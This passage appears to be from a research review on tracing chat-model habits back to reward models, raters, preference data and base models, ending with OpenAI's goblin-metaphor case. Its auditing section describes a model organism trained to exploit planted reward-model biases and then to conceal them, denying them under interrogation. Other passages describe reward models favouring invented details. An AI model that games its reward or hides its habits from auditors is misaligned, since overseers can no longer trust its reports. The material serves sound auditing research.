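Another language model adds each proposed feature to existing replies. The reward model scores the versions with and without the feature, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses between them. The search keeps the features that raise the reward model's score most and that the judge chooses least often. A language model writes variations on these features, and the process runs for five rounds. A final test applies the remaining features to new prompts, using three different rewriting models, and corrects statistically for the number of features tested.

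After removing duplicates and harmless features by hand, the researchers had 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They tested these on a further set of unseen prompts and required at least two of the three rewriters to show the effect. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge, meaning that the reward model preferred the feature and the judge disliked it. Six of the ten were:

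| Feature | Topic | Rise in score, by rewriter | How often the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| An unsourced quotation from an official | Invented events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8 to 18% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17 to 26% |
| A claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11 to 12% |
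| Short definitions in brackets | The model's consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26 to 39% |
| An opening claim to be objective | Opinions on politics | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36 to 41% |

The judge's opinion matters for finding faults in a reward model, but not for tracing a trait. Three more candidates reliably raised the score without reliably displeasing the judge, including the closing phrase "Hope this helps!", which added about 0.9 points. An investigator tracing traits would count these three as findings, bringing the total to 13 confirmed preferences.

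The spacing result came about by accident, when typing errors were added to the search as a feature because one sampled reply contained one. Typing errors lowered the score by 0.40 and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but the next variation, extra spaces, raised it by 0.91, which led to triple spaces. The researchers then tried triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect ranged from +2.37 for people seeking support for a conspiracy theory to −3.68 for workplace emails, with 13 topics positive and 7 negative. The mean across topics is only 0.07, so a test on a general mixture of prompts would probably have found nothing. This is a strong reason to run paired rewrites on the prompts where a trait appears.

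It also shows the limits of what a preference can explain. None of the sampled replies originally had triple spaces, and reinforcement learning cannot amplify what a policy never writes. The researchers note that a chat model may never learn some of the preferences they found.

The reward model's preference for invented details is a more plausible source of a real habit in the chat model. After the search found the unsourced quotations, the researchers wrote a broader description by hand, covering any specific details about an event that never happened. Adding such details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the embellished version in only 15.6 per cent of pairs. The preference for unsourced quotations was therefore a special case of a wider preference for invented details. Because a search may describe a reward model's preference too narrowly,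 an investigator should test broader and neighbouring descriptions before settling on one.

Some of the other findings may be less specific than they look. Many of the original replies were one-line refusals, such as "I can't help with that." Adding advice about mental health to such a reply also makes it longer and less curt, and the reward model may favour any polite addition. The search also used single rewrites, comparing the original replies directly with the rewritten versions, because the originals rarely had the feature. Accidental improvements could therefore count in the feature's favour. The researchers told the rewriters not to correct mistakes, and using three rewriters gives some protection, but not against a change that all three tend to make. Repeating the tests behind the 13 positive results with double rewrites, and with an unrelated sentence of the same length as a control,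 would resolve much of this doubt.

The researchers planted known biases to find out what the search might miss. They altered a reward model's scores to favour an opening such as "Sure", section headers or lists, added random noise, and checked whether the first step proposed the right feature. It often did, even when the noise was much larger than the planted bias. The researchers take this as a sign that the language model does not strictly propose features that separate high scores from low ones. It may propose conspicuous features whatever the scores are. The feature's frequency affected detection more than the noise did. Detection was best when many of the sampled replies had the feature and many lacked it. The success rates are rough estimates because each setting had only ten runs, and the test covered only the proposal step, not the later rounds of variation that led to triple spaces.

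Judge models need a similar search when they supply the reward. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, add known biases to wrong answers, collect the cases in which these mislead the judge, and have it explain its choices at length. A larger model then checks the explanations for signs of further biases. Across seven open models, the method found between 14 and 48 biases per model, and adding them to wrong answers raised the judges' error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. These counts are not comparable with the ten from Wang and colleagues' search, because Lai and colleagues accepted any bias that raised the error rate at all, and some of the small effects may be noise. Within one family of models, the number of biases found fell from 48 at 1.5 billion parameters to 19 at 14 billion.

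### Explanations for single pairs of replies

An investigator may also want to know why one particular reply scored higher than another. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to answer this question. The language model reads a prompt and two replies and writes several short explanations, each naming one feature that someone could add or remove with a small edit.

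The researchers check each explanation with two tests. In the add test, a language model adds the feature named in the explanation to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its score. In the remove test, it removes the feature from the higher-scoring reply, which should lower its score. They first trained the explainer on explanations written by GPT-4o. They then sampled new explanations for 4,000 pairs of replies, tested them, and used DPO to favour those that passed both tests over those that did not.

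In one example, two replies gave wrong solutions to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. One set out its steps and scored 4.81, and the other gave only an answer and scored 2.39. Correctness can't explain the gap, since both were wrong. The explainer attributed the gap to the step-by-step working. Adding steps to the shorter reply raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the longer one lowered its score by 3.59.

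Some edits change more than the feature being tested. Another explanation was that a reply scored higher because it answered directly before giving context. The prompt asked why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring reply falsely stated that they have wings. The add test put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit put the answer first, but it also stated the truth more plainly, and either change could have raised the score.

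For 300 new pairs of replies with three explanations each, the best explainer for each reward model had these success rates:

| Reward model | Add test | Remove test | Both | Both, using GPT-4o without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 65% | 59% | 48% | 36% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 61% | 56% | 45% | 38% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 59% | 52% | 41% | 35% |

Even for the best combination, more than half the explanations failed at least one test. A pass also requires only a change in the right direction, however small. If each edit raised or lowered the score at random, with equal probability, a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests by chance. If correct explanations always passed and incorrect ones passed a quarter of the time, a success rate of 48 per cent would mean that about 31 per cent of the explanations were correct. The true share could be higher, because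 a correct explanation can fail if the edit is clumsy or if a feature that helps one reply adds nothing to another.

The explanations did much better on another measure in the same study. When another model had to pick the reply that fitted an explanation, it chose the higher-scoring one 92 per cent of the time for FsfairX-LLaMA3. The explanations therefore nearly always describe a real difference between the two replies, but often that difference has not been shown to affect the score in both directions. A fluent explanation of why a reply scored well is a hypothesis that should be tested on many other replies.

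The explainer is more useful for producing many such suspicions at once. The researchers grouped its explanations of 100 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B into 15 recurring preferences, including friendly rapport, a closing restatement of the main point, and a stated confidence level. Each is specific enough to test with paired rewrites.

### Features inside the reward model

With access to a reward model's weights, an investigator can also look for preferences in its internal calculations. At each layer, the model represents every piece of text as a list of several thousand numbers, and a single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns, called features, out of a dictionary of many thousands:

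x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_Mf_M

Here x is the list of numbers, the f's are the features, and the a's are the features' activity levels. Training keeps nearly all the a's at zero for any given text. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. They measure its effect by setting its activity to zero and recomputing the score with the rest of the reward model.

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how individual features affect the score from an open reward model with 7 billion parameters. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 32,000 features on each of six layers. Removing every feature one at a time would have been too slow, so they estimated each feature's effect with a linear approximation, then individually removed the 300 with the largest estimates.

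One feature, number 11612, was active on the phrase "I don't know". In one preference pair, removing it raised the score of the chosen reply, which contained the phrase, by 1.23 points, from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected reply's score did not change because the feature was not active there. On a prompt where "I don't know" was the intended answer, the phrase scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Removing the feature narrowed such gaps but did not close them. Part of the remaining gap came from punctuation, because some test replies lacked a full stop and the model gave higher scores to replies that had one.

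Similar gaps remained in other cases. The reward model gave lower scores to replies containing web addresses, and removing the five most influential features for parts of those addresses did not raise the scores to the level of other replies. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and removing four related features brought the score back to that of the plain answer in only two of the test replies. Removing features can therefore show that a phrase affects the score without accounting for the whole effect. The rest may lie in features that the autoencoder split up, missed or represented badly. The autoencoders for the later layers, which are closest to the score, were also the hardest to interpret.

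Readers raised two objections that still apply. One asked whether the method beats simply reading high-scoring replies, guessing what they have in common and editing a reply to check. Riggs answered that features also isolate an effect, and can reveal when an edit has accidentally changed something else that affects the score, such as punctuation. Another reader noted that the artificial test replies might show only how the reward model handles unusual text. The same reader had also counted phrases in the training data and found 940 pairs with web addresses only in the rejected reply and 199 with them only in the chosen one. The reward model's penalty for web addresses therefore has an obvious source, but the model may score them more sensibly in ordinary replies.

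Later work tries to make the features easier to use. *SAFER* (2025) compares feature activity on the chosen and rejected replies in a safety dataset to find the features that respond to safety. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that developers can trace each score to a small number of features. This design helps developers who are training a new reward model, but it cannot explain the scores of an existing one. Wang and colleagues tried autoencoders before settling on their search, and found them less productive for discovering undesirable preferences.

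### Audits with planted preferences

The full list of an ordinary model's preferences is unknown, so nobody can say how many a method has missed. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test case for which the list is known. It is a chat model, not a reward model, so it tests whether an auditor can infer the preferences that shaped a finished assistant.

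The researchers first trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents written to describe 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then sampled replies to many prompts and rewarded each reply for every relevant bias it catered to. They used DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to teach the model to exploit the biases. Finally, they trained it to hide what it was doing.

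The researchers removed from the DPO data every example in which any of five biases was relevant or present, but the model came to exploit these five more often too. Its earlier training text had described reward models as favouring these features, and training on the other biases apparently taught it to act on those descriptions. A trait can therefore become more common during preference training even if no preference pair favours it. Nobody has shown that this happens by accident in a commercial model, but pretraining text now includes many discussions of what reward models favour. A paired rewrite test on the actual reward would expose such a case by showing that adding the trait doesn't increase the reward, even though the trait has become more common.

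Asking the model about its habits proved unreliable. In one conversation, the model had given a probability as both odds and a percentage, and had recommended documentaries. When asked why, the version from before the concealment training attributed both habits to reward model biases. The version from after it described them as helpful to the user, and almost never disclosed the biases in 100 automated interrogations per setting, even when the questioner already knew about them. The researchers also had the model write the user's side of the conversation, or complete a text about an assistant with strange habits. In the original version of this audit, built by Marks and colleagues, these two methods produced information about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples respectively. In the replication, both rates were close to zero. A chat model's own account of where a trait came from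 is therefore weak evidence, whether it attributes the trait to the reward or denies any influence.

The researchers found a better lead with an autoencoder. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies was also active where the model exploited a bias, such as by adding a film recommendation or urging the user to vote. The feature was also active on the documents describing the biases. However, in the original Llama model, it was active on chemistry and other technical text. The researchers also already knew what they were looking for, and they did not test whether an auditor without that knowledge would have recognised the feature's significance.

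### Choosing a method

The search, the explainer and the autoencoder are best for finding possible preferences, and double rewrites of the policy's own replies are best for confirming them. An investigator who already suspects a trait can go straight to the rewrites. Tracing also costs less than the full search by Wang and colleagues because the investigator doesn't need to determine whether a preference is bad, and the judge model was that search's largest expense.

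| Method | Access needed | Cost | Typical false positive | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double rewrites | Scores | About $60 for 25,000 short texts | A change that always accompanies the trait, such as shorter text in lists | Traits nobody thought of, or preferences that cancel out across topics |
| Automated search | Scores | Many rewrites per candidate, plus a judge model if used | Accidental improvements, or any addition to a very short reply | Traits that are rare in the sampled replies |
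| Trained explainer | Scores | About 3.5 hours on one GPU for a small explainer, plus rewrites for thousands of pairs | A real difference between two replies that did not affect the score | Traits that both replies share |
| Sparse autoencoder | The reward model's weights | Training on about 125 million tokens, then interpreting features by hand | A feature with several meanings, or an effect seen only on artificial text | Preferences spread over many features |
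| Questioning the chat model | The finished assistant | Low | An explanation repeated from text the model has read | Habits the model has learned to explain away |

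## Tracing a preference back to raters, data or the base model

If paired rewrites show that a reward model scores replies higher when they contain lists, it may have learned this from raters who liked lists, or from preference pairs in which the better replies happened to have more lists. It may also have inherited the leaning from the language model its developers started from. The developers can fairly say that users wanted lists only if raters chose replies because they had lists, and those raters resembled the users.

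### What raters chose

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a toolkit that measures which traits go with raters' choices. It starts from preference pairs that already have human labels. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads both replies and picks the one that shows more of a trait, such as confidence or politeness, or answers that the trait does not apply. It does this for 40 traits, which the researchers collected from earlier work on the habits of chat models. The toolkit then compares these trait labels with the human labels:

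strength = κ × relevance, where κ = 2a − 1

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picked one reply as showing more of the trait. Among those pairs, *a* is the share in which the human rater preferred the same reply. If raters ignored the trait, *a* would be about one half and the strength about zero. In data from Chatbot Arena, one reply had more structured formatting in 71 per cent of pairs, and voters chose it in 62 per cent of those, so κ is 0.24 and the strength is 0.17.

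The researchers compared three datasets. Chatbot Arena supplied 10,000 conversations from the summer of 2024. MultiPref contains 10,000 pairs, each labelled by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations in which a demographically varied group discussed controversial topics.

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref (human labels) | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
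| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| More examples | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| More confident | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| More polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| More formal | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.29 | −0.23 |

Structured formatting had the highest strength in Chatbot Arena, and verbosity had the highest in MultiPref and PRISM. Conciseness had the lowest in all three datasets. An avoidant tone had the second lowest in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, while no trait in MultiPref other than conciseness fell below −0.01. Raters tended to choose more polite responses in MultiPref and PRISM, but politeness made almost no difference in Chatbot Arena.

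Multiplying by relevance ranks common traits higher, which can hide a strong preference about a rare one. Only 7 per cent of the Chatbot Arena pairs differed in whether a reply refused, so refusal has a strength of −0.05, even though voters chose the refusing reply in only about one in eight of those pairs (κ = −0.75). κ is therefore more useful than strength for tracing a refusal habit.

Preferences also varied with the kind of rater. In MultiPref, the preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, and the preference for structured formatting increased in the same order. The researchers suggest that non-experts, and language models even more, may rely on simpler rules of thumb. A laboratory that replaces expert labels with a language model's may therefore unintentionally strengthen a preference for long, structured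 replies.

The strength of a trait has the same weakness as the reward gap, because it compares different replies. Findeis and colleagues call a trait "encouraged" when it correlates with raters' choices, but note that raters may have had other reasons for choosing as they did. For example, voters in Chatbot Arena chose the more verbose reply in about 58 per cent of pairs. In the paired rewrites of Bharadwaj and colleagues, which also used Chatbot Arena questions, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. This is probably because, when two different models answer a question, the longer answer often contains more useful material.

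The trait labels can also be wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand for ten traits. When the researchers and Gemini both considered a trait relevant, they agreed on which reply showed more of it 95 per cent of the time for verbosity and 89 per cent for structured formatting, but only 64 per cent for factual correctness. Gemini also tended to label the longer, better-formatted and more confident reply as the more correct one. It is therefore much less certain that voters favour correct answers than that they favour formatting.

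### Whether finished assistants follow the votes

The toolkit can also compare finished assistants by replacing the human label with one that always picks the reply of the model under study. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Chatbot Arena prompts to ten models and compared each reply with GPT-4o's. A positive strength means the model showed the trait more often than GPT-4o did.

| Model | More verbose | More bold and italics | Compliments the question |
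|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | −0.43 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.26 | −0.42 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.04 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.38 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

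GPT-5.1-Chat was less verbose than GPT-4o on nearly every prompt. Raters' general preference for longer replies cannot explain such a sharp move in the other direction. If assistants simply reflected votes like those in Chatbot Arena, their replies should all have stayed long and heavily formatted. Across all 40 traits, the ChatGPT models also varied about twice as much from release to release as the Claude or Gemini models.

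The researchers also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an experimental one that appeared on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 and the one Meta released. The experimental version was more verbose (0.97), more enthusiastic (0.95) and more likely to compliment the question (0.92). These figures measure how consistently the two versions differed, not by how much. In the Chatbot Arena votes from 2024, enthusiasm had a strength of only 0.03 and compliments 0.02, so those votes alone would only weakly explain the experimental version's manner.

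These comparisons depend on which model labels the traits. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the labeller, the measured strength of casual language in GPT-5.1-Chat rose from 0.03 to 0.63. The traits in the table changed less; the largest change was in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's use of bold and italics, from −0.42 to −0.18. The researchers advise confirming any difference between model families with a labeller from another family.

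### What the preference pairs could teach

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find traits from the data instead of starting with a predefined list. They turn each reply in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network described earlier, then splits this difference into 32 features, of which about four are active in any one pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is very active and describes how the replies differ. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the description does not predict its activity.

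They then estimate each feature's effect on raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's activity, ℓ is the difference in length between the replies, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with a reply being chosen, after controlling for length.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised a reply's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, even with length held constant, and refusing lowered it by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, a reply's chance of winning fell by 14 points if it went along with a violent or illegal request, and by the same amount if it expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. Slang and informal language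 raised the chance of winning by 7 points on Reddit, but raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked informality.

Labs often mix such datasets. A reward model trained on both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF receives conflicting labels about refusals, and its preference may depend on how many pairs came from each. The claim that raters disliked refusals would then be true of only one of the two groups of raters.

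Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that raters express from those that a dataset can measure, which are limited to traits that differ between the paired replies. Which traits can differ depends on how developers produce the replies. The replies in PRISM come from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Another dataset, Community Alignment, uses one model prompted to give four replies reflecting different values, and these differ in content but have much the same style. An investigator can check which traits differ before looking at any labels. If the replies in a dataset hardly ever differ in a trait, a strong preference for that trait probably came from somewhere else.

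These features capture much, but not all, of what raters' choices reveal. Using only the features, the researchers predicted choices better than guessing, with 67 per cent of the improvement that a reward model achieves. For one dataset, they also had raters' written reasons. Of these, 60.4 per cent matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3 per cent for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

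The features still only correlate with raters' choices, and the researchers say they cannot be sure that any of them caused those choices. They add that a model can learn a feature either way. Changing the labels gives firmer evidence about the source. In the Chatbot Arena data, voters had preferred some unsafe replies to refusals. When the researchers relabelled these harmful examples, the resulting reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2 rose by 37 per cent with no loss in overall performance. The original votes had therefore caused at least part of the model's weakness on safety.

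### What one dataset added to a reward model

Developers often train a reward model on several datasets in turn, so it may have a preference before it is trained on the dataset suspected of causing it. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The developers had trained one version on three datasets about tasks such as summarising, and the other on the same three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text in HH-RLHF for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment.

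The researchers then fitted this equation to each version's scores:

r = α_i + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + ε

Each t is 1 if the text has a feature and 0 if not, and ε is the part of the score that the features do not explain. Each pair has its own constant, α_i, which removes score differences between prompts. Each β, which the researchers call a feature imprint, estimates how many points a feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

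Adding HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on scores that ranged from roughly −8 to 7, and lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model already favored eloquence without HH-RLHF, so that preference must have come from the earlier datasets or the underlying language model. Someone who examined only the final reward model might wrongly attribute it to HH-RLHF.

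*SEAL* also reports that the final reward model disagreed with the human label in 26 per cent of pairs. The abstract links this figure to pairs on which a language model disagreed with the humans, but the paper calculates it over all 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. The figure comes from one reward model, with 435 million parameters, scoring a dataset it was trained on. Training on HH-RLHF lowered the disagreement rate from 43 per cent, but in 8 per cent of pairs the model went from agreeing with the human label to disagreeing.

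Not all of the 26 per cent are errors by the reward model. Where both versions disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label in only 34 per cent of pairs, compared with 86 per cent where both versions agreed with it. Many of the labels in the first group may be wrong, or may be for pairs where neither reply is clearly better. But Revel and colleagues also found that rewriting replies in a more positive tone made disagreement with the human label more likely, which suggests that tone can shift the score away from what raters intended.

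### What the base model brought with it

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model's scores reflect what its base model learned in pretraining. It uses exhaustive token search, in which the reward model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its fixed vocabulary as the reply to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This identifies exactly which one-token replies the reward model scores highest and lowest, without depending on what a chat model happens to write.

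When Christian and colleagues first used this method in 2025, they compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built from Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built from Meta's Llama favoured variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the base model accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how much their token rankings differed.

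The later study measured this difference with a psychology dictionary that classes words as agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), or communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family"). The researchers tested six Llama-based and four Gemma-based reward models on 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did on the "best" prompts, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the "worst" prompts.

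This leaning is relative, because Llama-based reward models also put more communion words than agency words at the top. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models.

The reversal on negative prompts suggests that the scores reflect the meaning of the words. Tests of words for five moral themes gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did as answers to both the best-thing and worst-thing prompts, which looks more like a preference for the words themselves than for authority.

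The researchers then looked for the same difference in the language models. They calculated how likely Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B were to answer with each word, and found the same pattern both in the versions trained as assistants and in the versions with only pretraining. To compare the two models across the whole vocabulary, they used a variant of the implicit reward from DPO:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

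Here p is the probability that Gemma gives a token and q is the probability that Llama gives it. A plain difference in logarithms produces huge values for meaningless tokens that neither model would write, so the formula weights the difference by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only the symbol that starts bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

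Gemma was much more likely than Llama to begin its one-word answer in bold, which is the result closest to a trait of manner. The study does not report whether Gemma-based reward models also score bold text higher, but the same method could test this.

### Whether more preference data removes the inheritance

Public reward models differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, kept every training setting the same, and varied the preference data. They trained one reward model from each on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a separate collection called Unified Feedback.

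With the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start. It narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and never closed. During training, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". The gap became small only with about 100,000 preference pairs or more, and the source of the data made little difference.

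Two further results suggest that 100,000 is not a general threshold. Reward models built from Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and the gap between them and the other two remained even with the most data tested. A public pair of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models also showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. However, the pair's developers used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may also preserve its leanings. The researchers' own experiments used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might remove more of the inherited leanings.

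The study measured scores for single words and did not train a chat model on them, so it does not show that a Llama-based reward model produces an assistant that talks more about freedom. For traits such as lists or apologies, the study is mainly useful for its experimental design. An investigator can train reward models from two different base models on the same preference pairs, then score the same paired rewrites with both. If only one reward model gives higher scores to the rewrites with the trait, the preference pairs alone cannot explain the difference. An investigator can also track a preference as a single reward model trains. A preference that is strongest at the start and then fades probably came from the base model, while one that grows probably came from the data.

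Inheritance also complicates the checks described earlier. The reward model and the chat model usually start from the same language model, so a leaning in that model can both make a trait more common in the reference model and raise the trait's reward score. The trait would then increase during reinforcement learning, and paired rewrites would confirm that the reward favours it, even though the preference came from pretraining.

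### Preferences for the style of particular models

Reward models may also favour the way particular language models write. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this with five reward models and ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 4,800 replies, they calculated how likely each language model was to write that text. A plain, predictable reply is likely under every model, so they subtracted the median for the other nine:

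style score for model m = s_m − median of s for the other models

Here s is the reply's log-probability per byte. A high style score means the reply resembles model m's writing more than the other models'. The researchers then measured how closely the reward followed the style score.

The correlation averaged about 0.1 in size for every reward model, or roughly 1 per cent of the variation in how the replies ranked. For some individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16 per cent of the variation. These correlations were positive for some models and negative for others, so some styles earned higher scores and others lower ones. The effect was about as large in the leading reward models as in an older one.

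Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up these styles from preference datasets, which contain many replies written by the same few model families, but they did not test this. They also cite Malik and colleagues, who found that reward models rank replies from their own base model's family slightly higher, which would point to the base model instead. Some of the correlation may not reflect style. Replies that resemble a capable model's writing may be better, and the calculation combines replies to different prompts, whose scores are not strictly comparable. Comparing scores for the same answer rewritten by several language models would better separate style from content.

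If the effect is real, a chat model could acquire another model's mannerisms through the reward, without training on that model's text. This could happen even if raters did not like those mannerisms, as long as they chose between replies that contained them.

### Whether users wanted it

A reward model can prefer what its raters did not, perhaps because it exaggerates small imbalances in its training data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggested. Christian and colleagues found clearer evidence of this mismatch. Their Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models learned from identical labels, so differences in what raters wanted cannot explain why one favoured "Freedom" and the other "Love".

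A preference that comes from raters may still not be what users want. The raters may be experts, paid crowdworkers, volunteers on a public website or another language model, and these groups disagree even about basic matters such as when to refuse. Thumbs-up votes in ChatGPT come from users, but each vote records a reaction to a single reply.

A developer could test the claim that users wanted a trait by recruiting people who resemble the assistant's users and having them choose between replies that differ only in that trait, without telling them which reply the reward model prefers. The claim is reasonable if the participants usually choose the reply with the trait and reward models built from different base models learn the same preference from the same labels. It fails if the participants usually choose the reply without the trait, even if the original raters mostly chose replies that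 had it.

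## How OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblin metaphors to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, explains why ChatGPT had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. A reply about a software fault, for example, might call the fault a little goblin. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage one optional personality, although the creatures also appeared in replies that did not use that personality.

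### From user complaints to the Nerdy personality

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

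Percentages like these do not give the starting rate, and a word can become more common for good reasons. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so identifying one requires checking how the model uses the word. When OpenAI later checked other creatures, it classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

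With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase, and OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personalities. These are optional styles that a user can select, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for the Nerdy personality described a playful mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of replies gives its rate relative to the ChatGPT average:

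Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other replies: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

Replies under Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies did. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the concentration alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because Nerdy's system prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose Nerdy may ask different questions.

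OpenAI also published a chart of the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives these figures from it:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |

Mentions fell only under the Efficient and Professional personalities. If the chart shows rates per reply, and replies outside Nerdy changed on average as the default ones did, then GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often under Nerdy as elsewhere (78 × 1.64 / 39.8), compared with 78 times as often for GPT-5.4. If the Nerdy prompt stayed the same between the two releases, its wording cannot explain this increase. The more likely explanation is that training changed how the model responded to the prompt.

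### The reward that favoured creature words

OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score replies containing either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined.

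OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2 per cent requires at least 21, with 16 of them positive. If positive and negative results were equally likely and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would be positive only about 1.3 per cent of the time, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. The percentage does not measure the size of the preference. A reward can favour a word slightly in most datasets and penalise it heavily in the rest.

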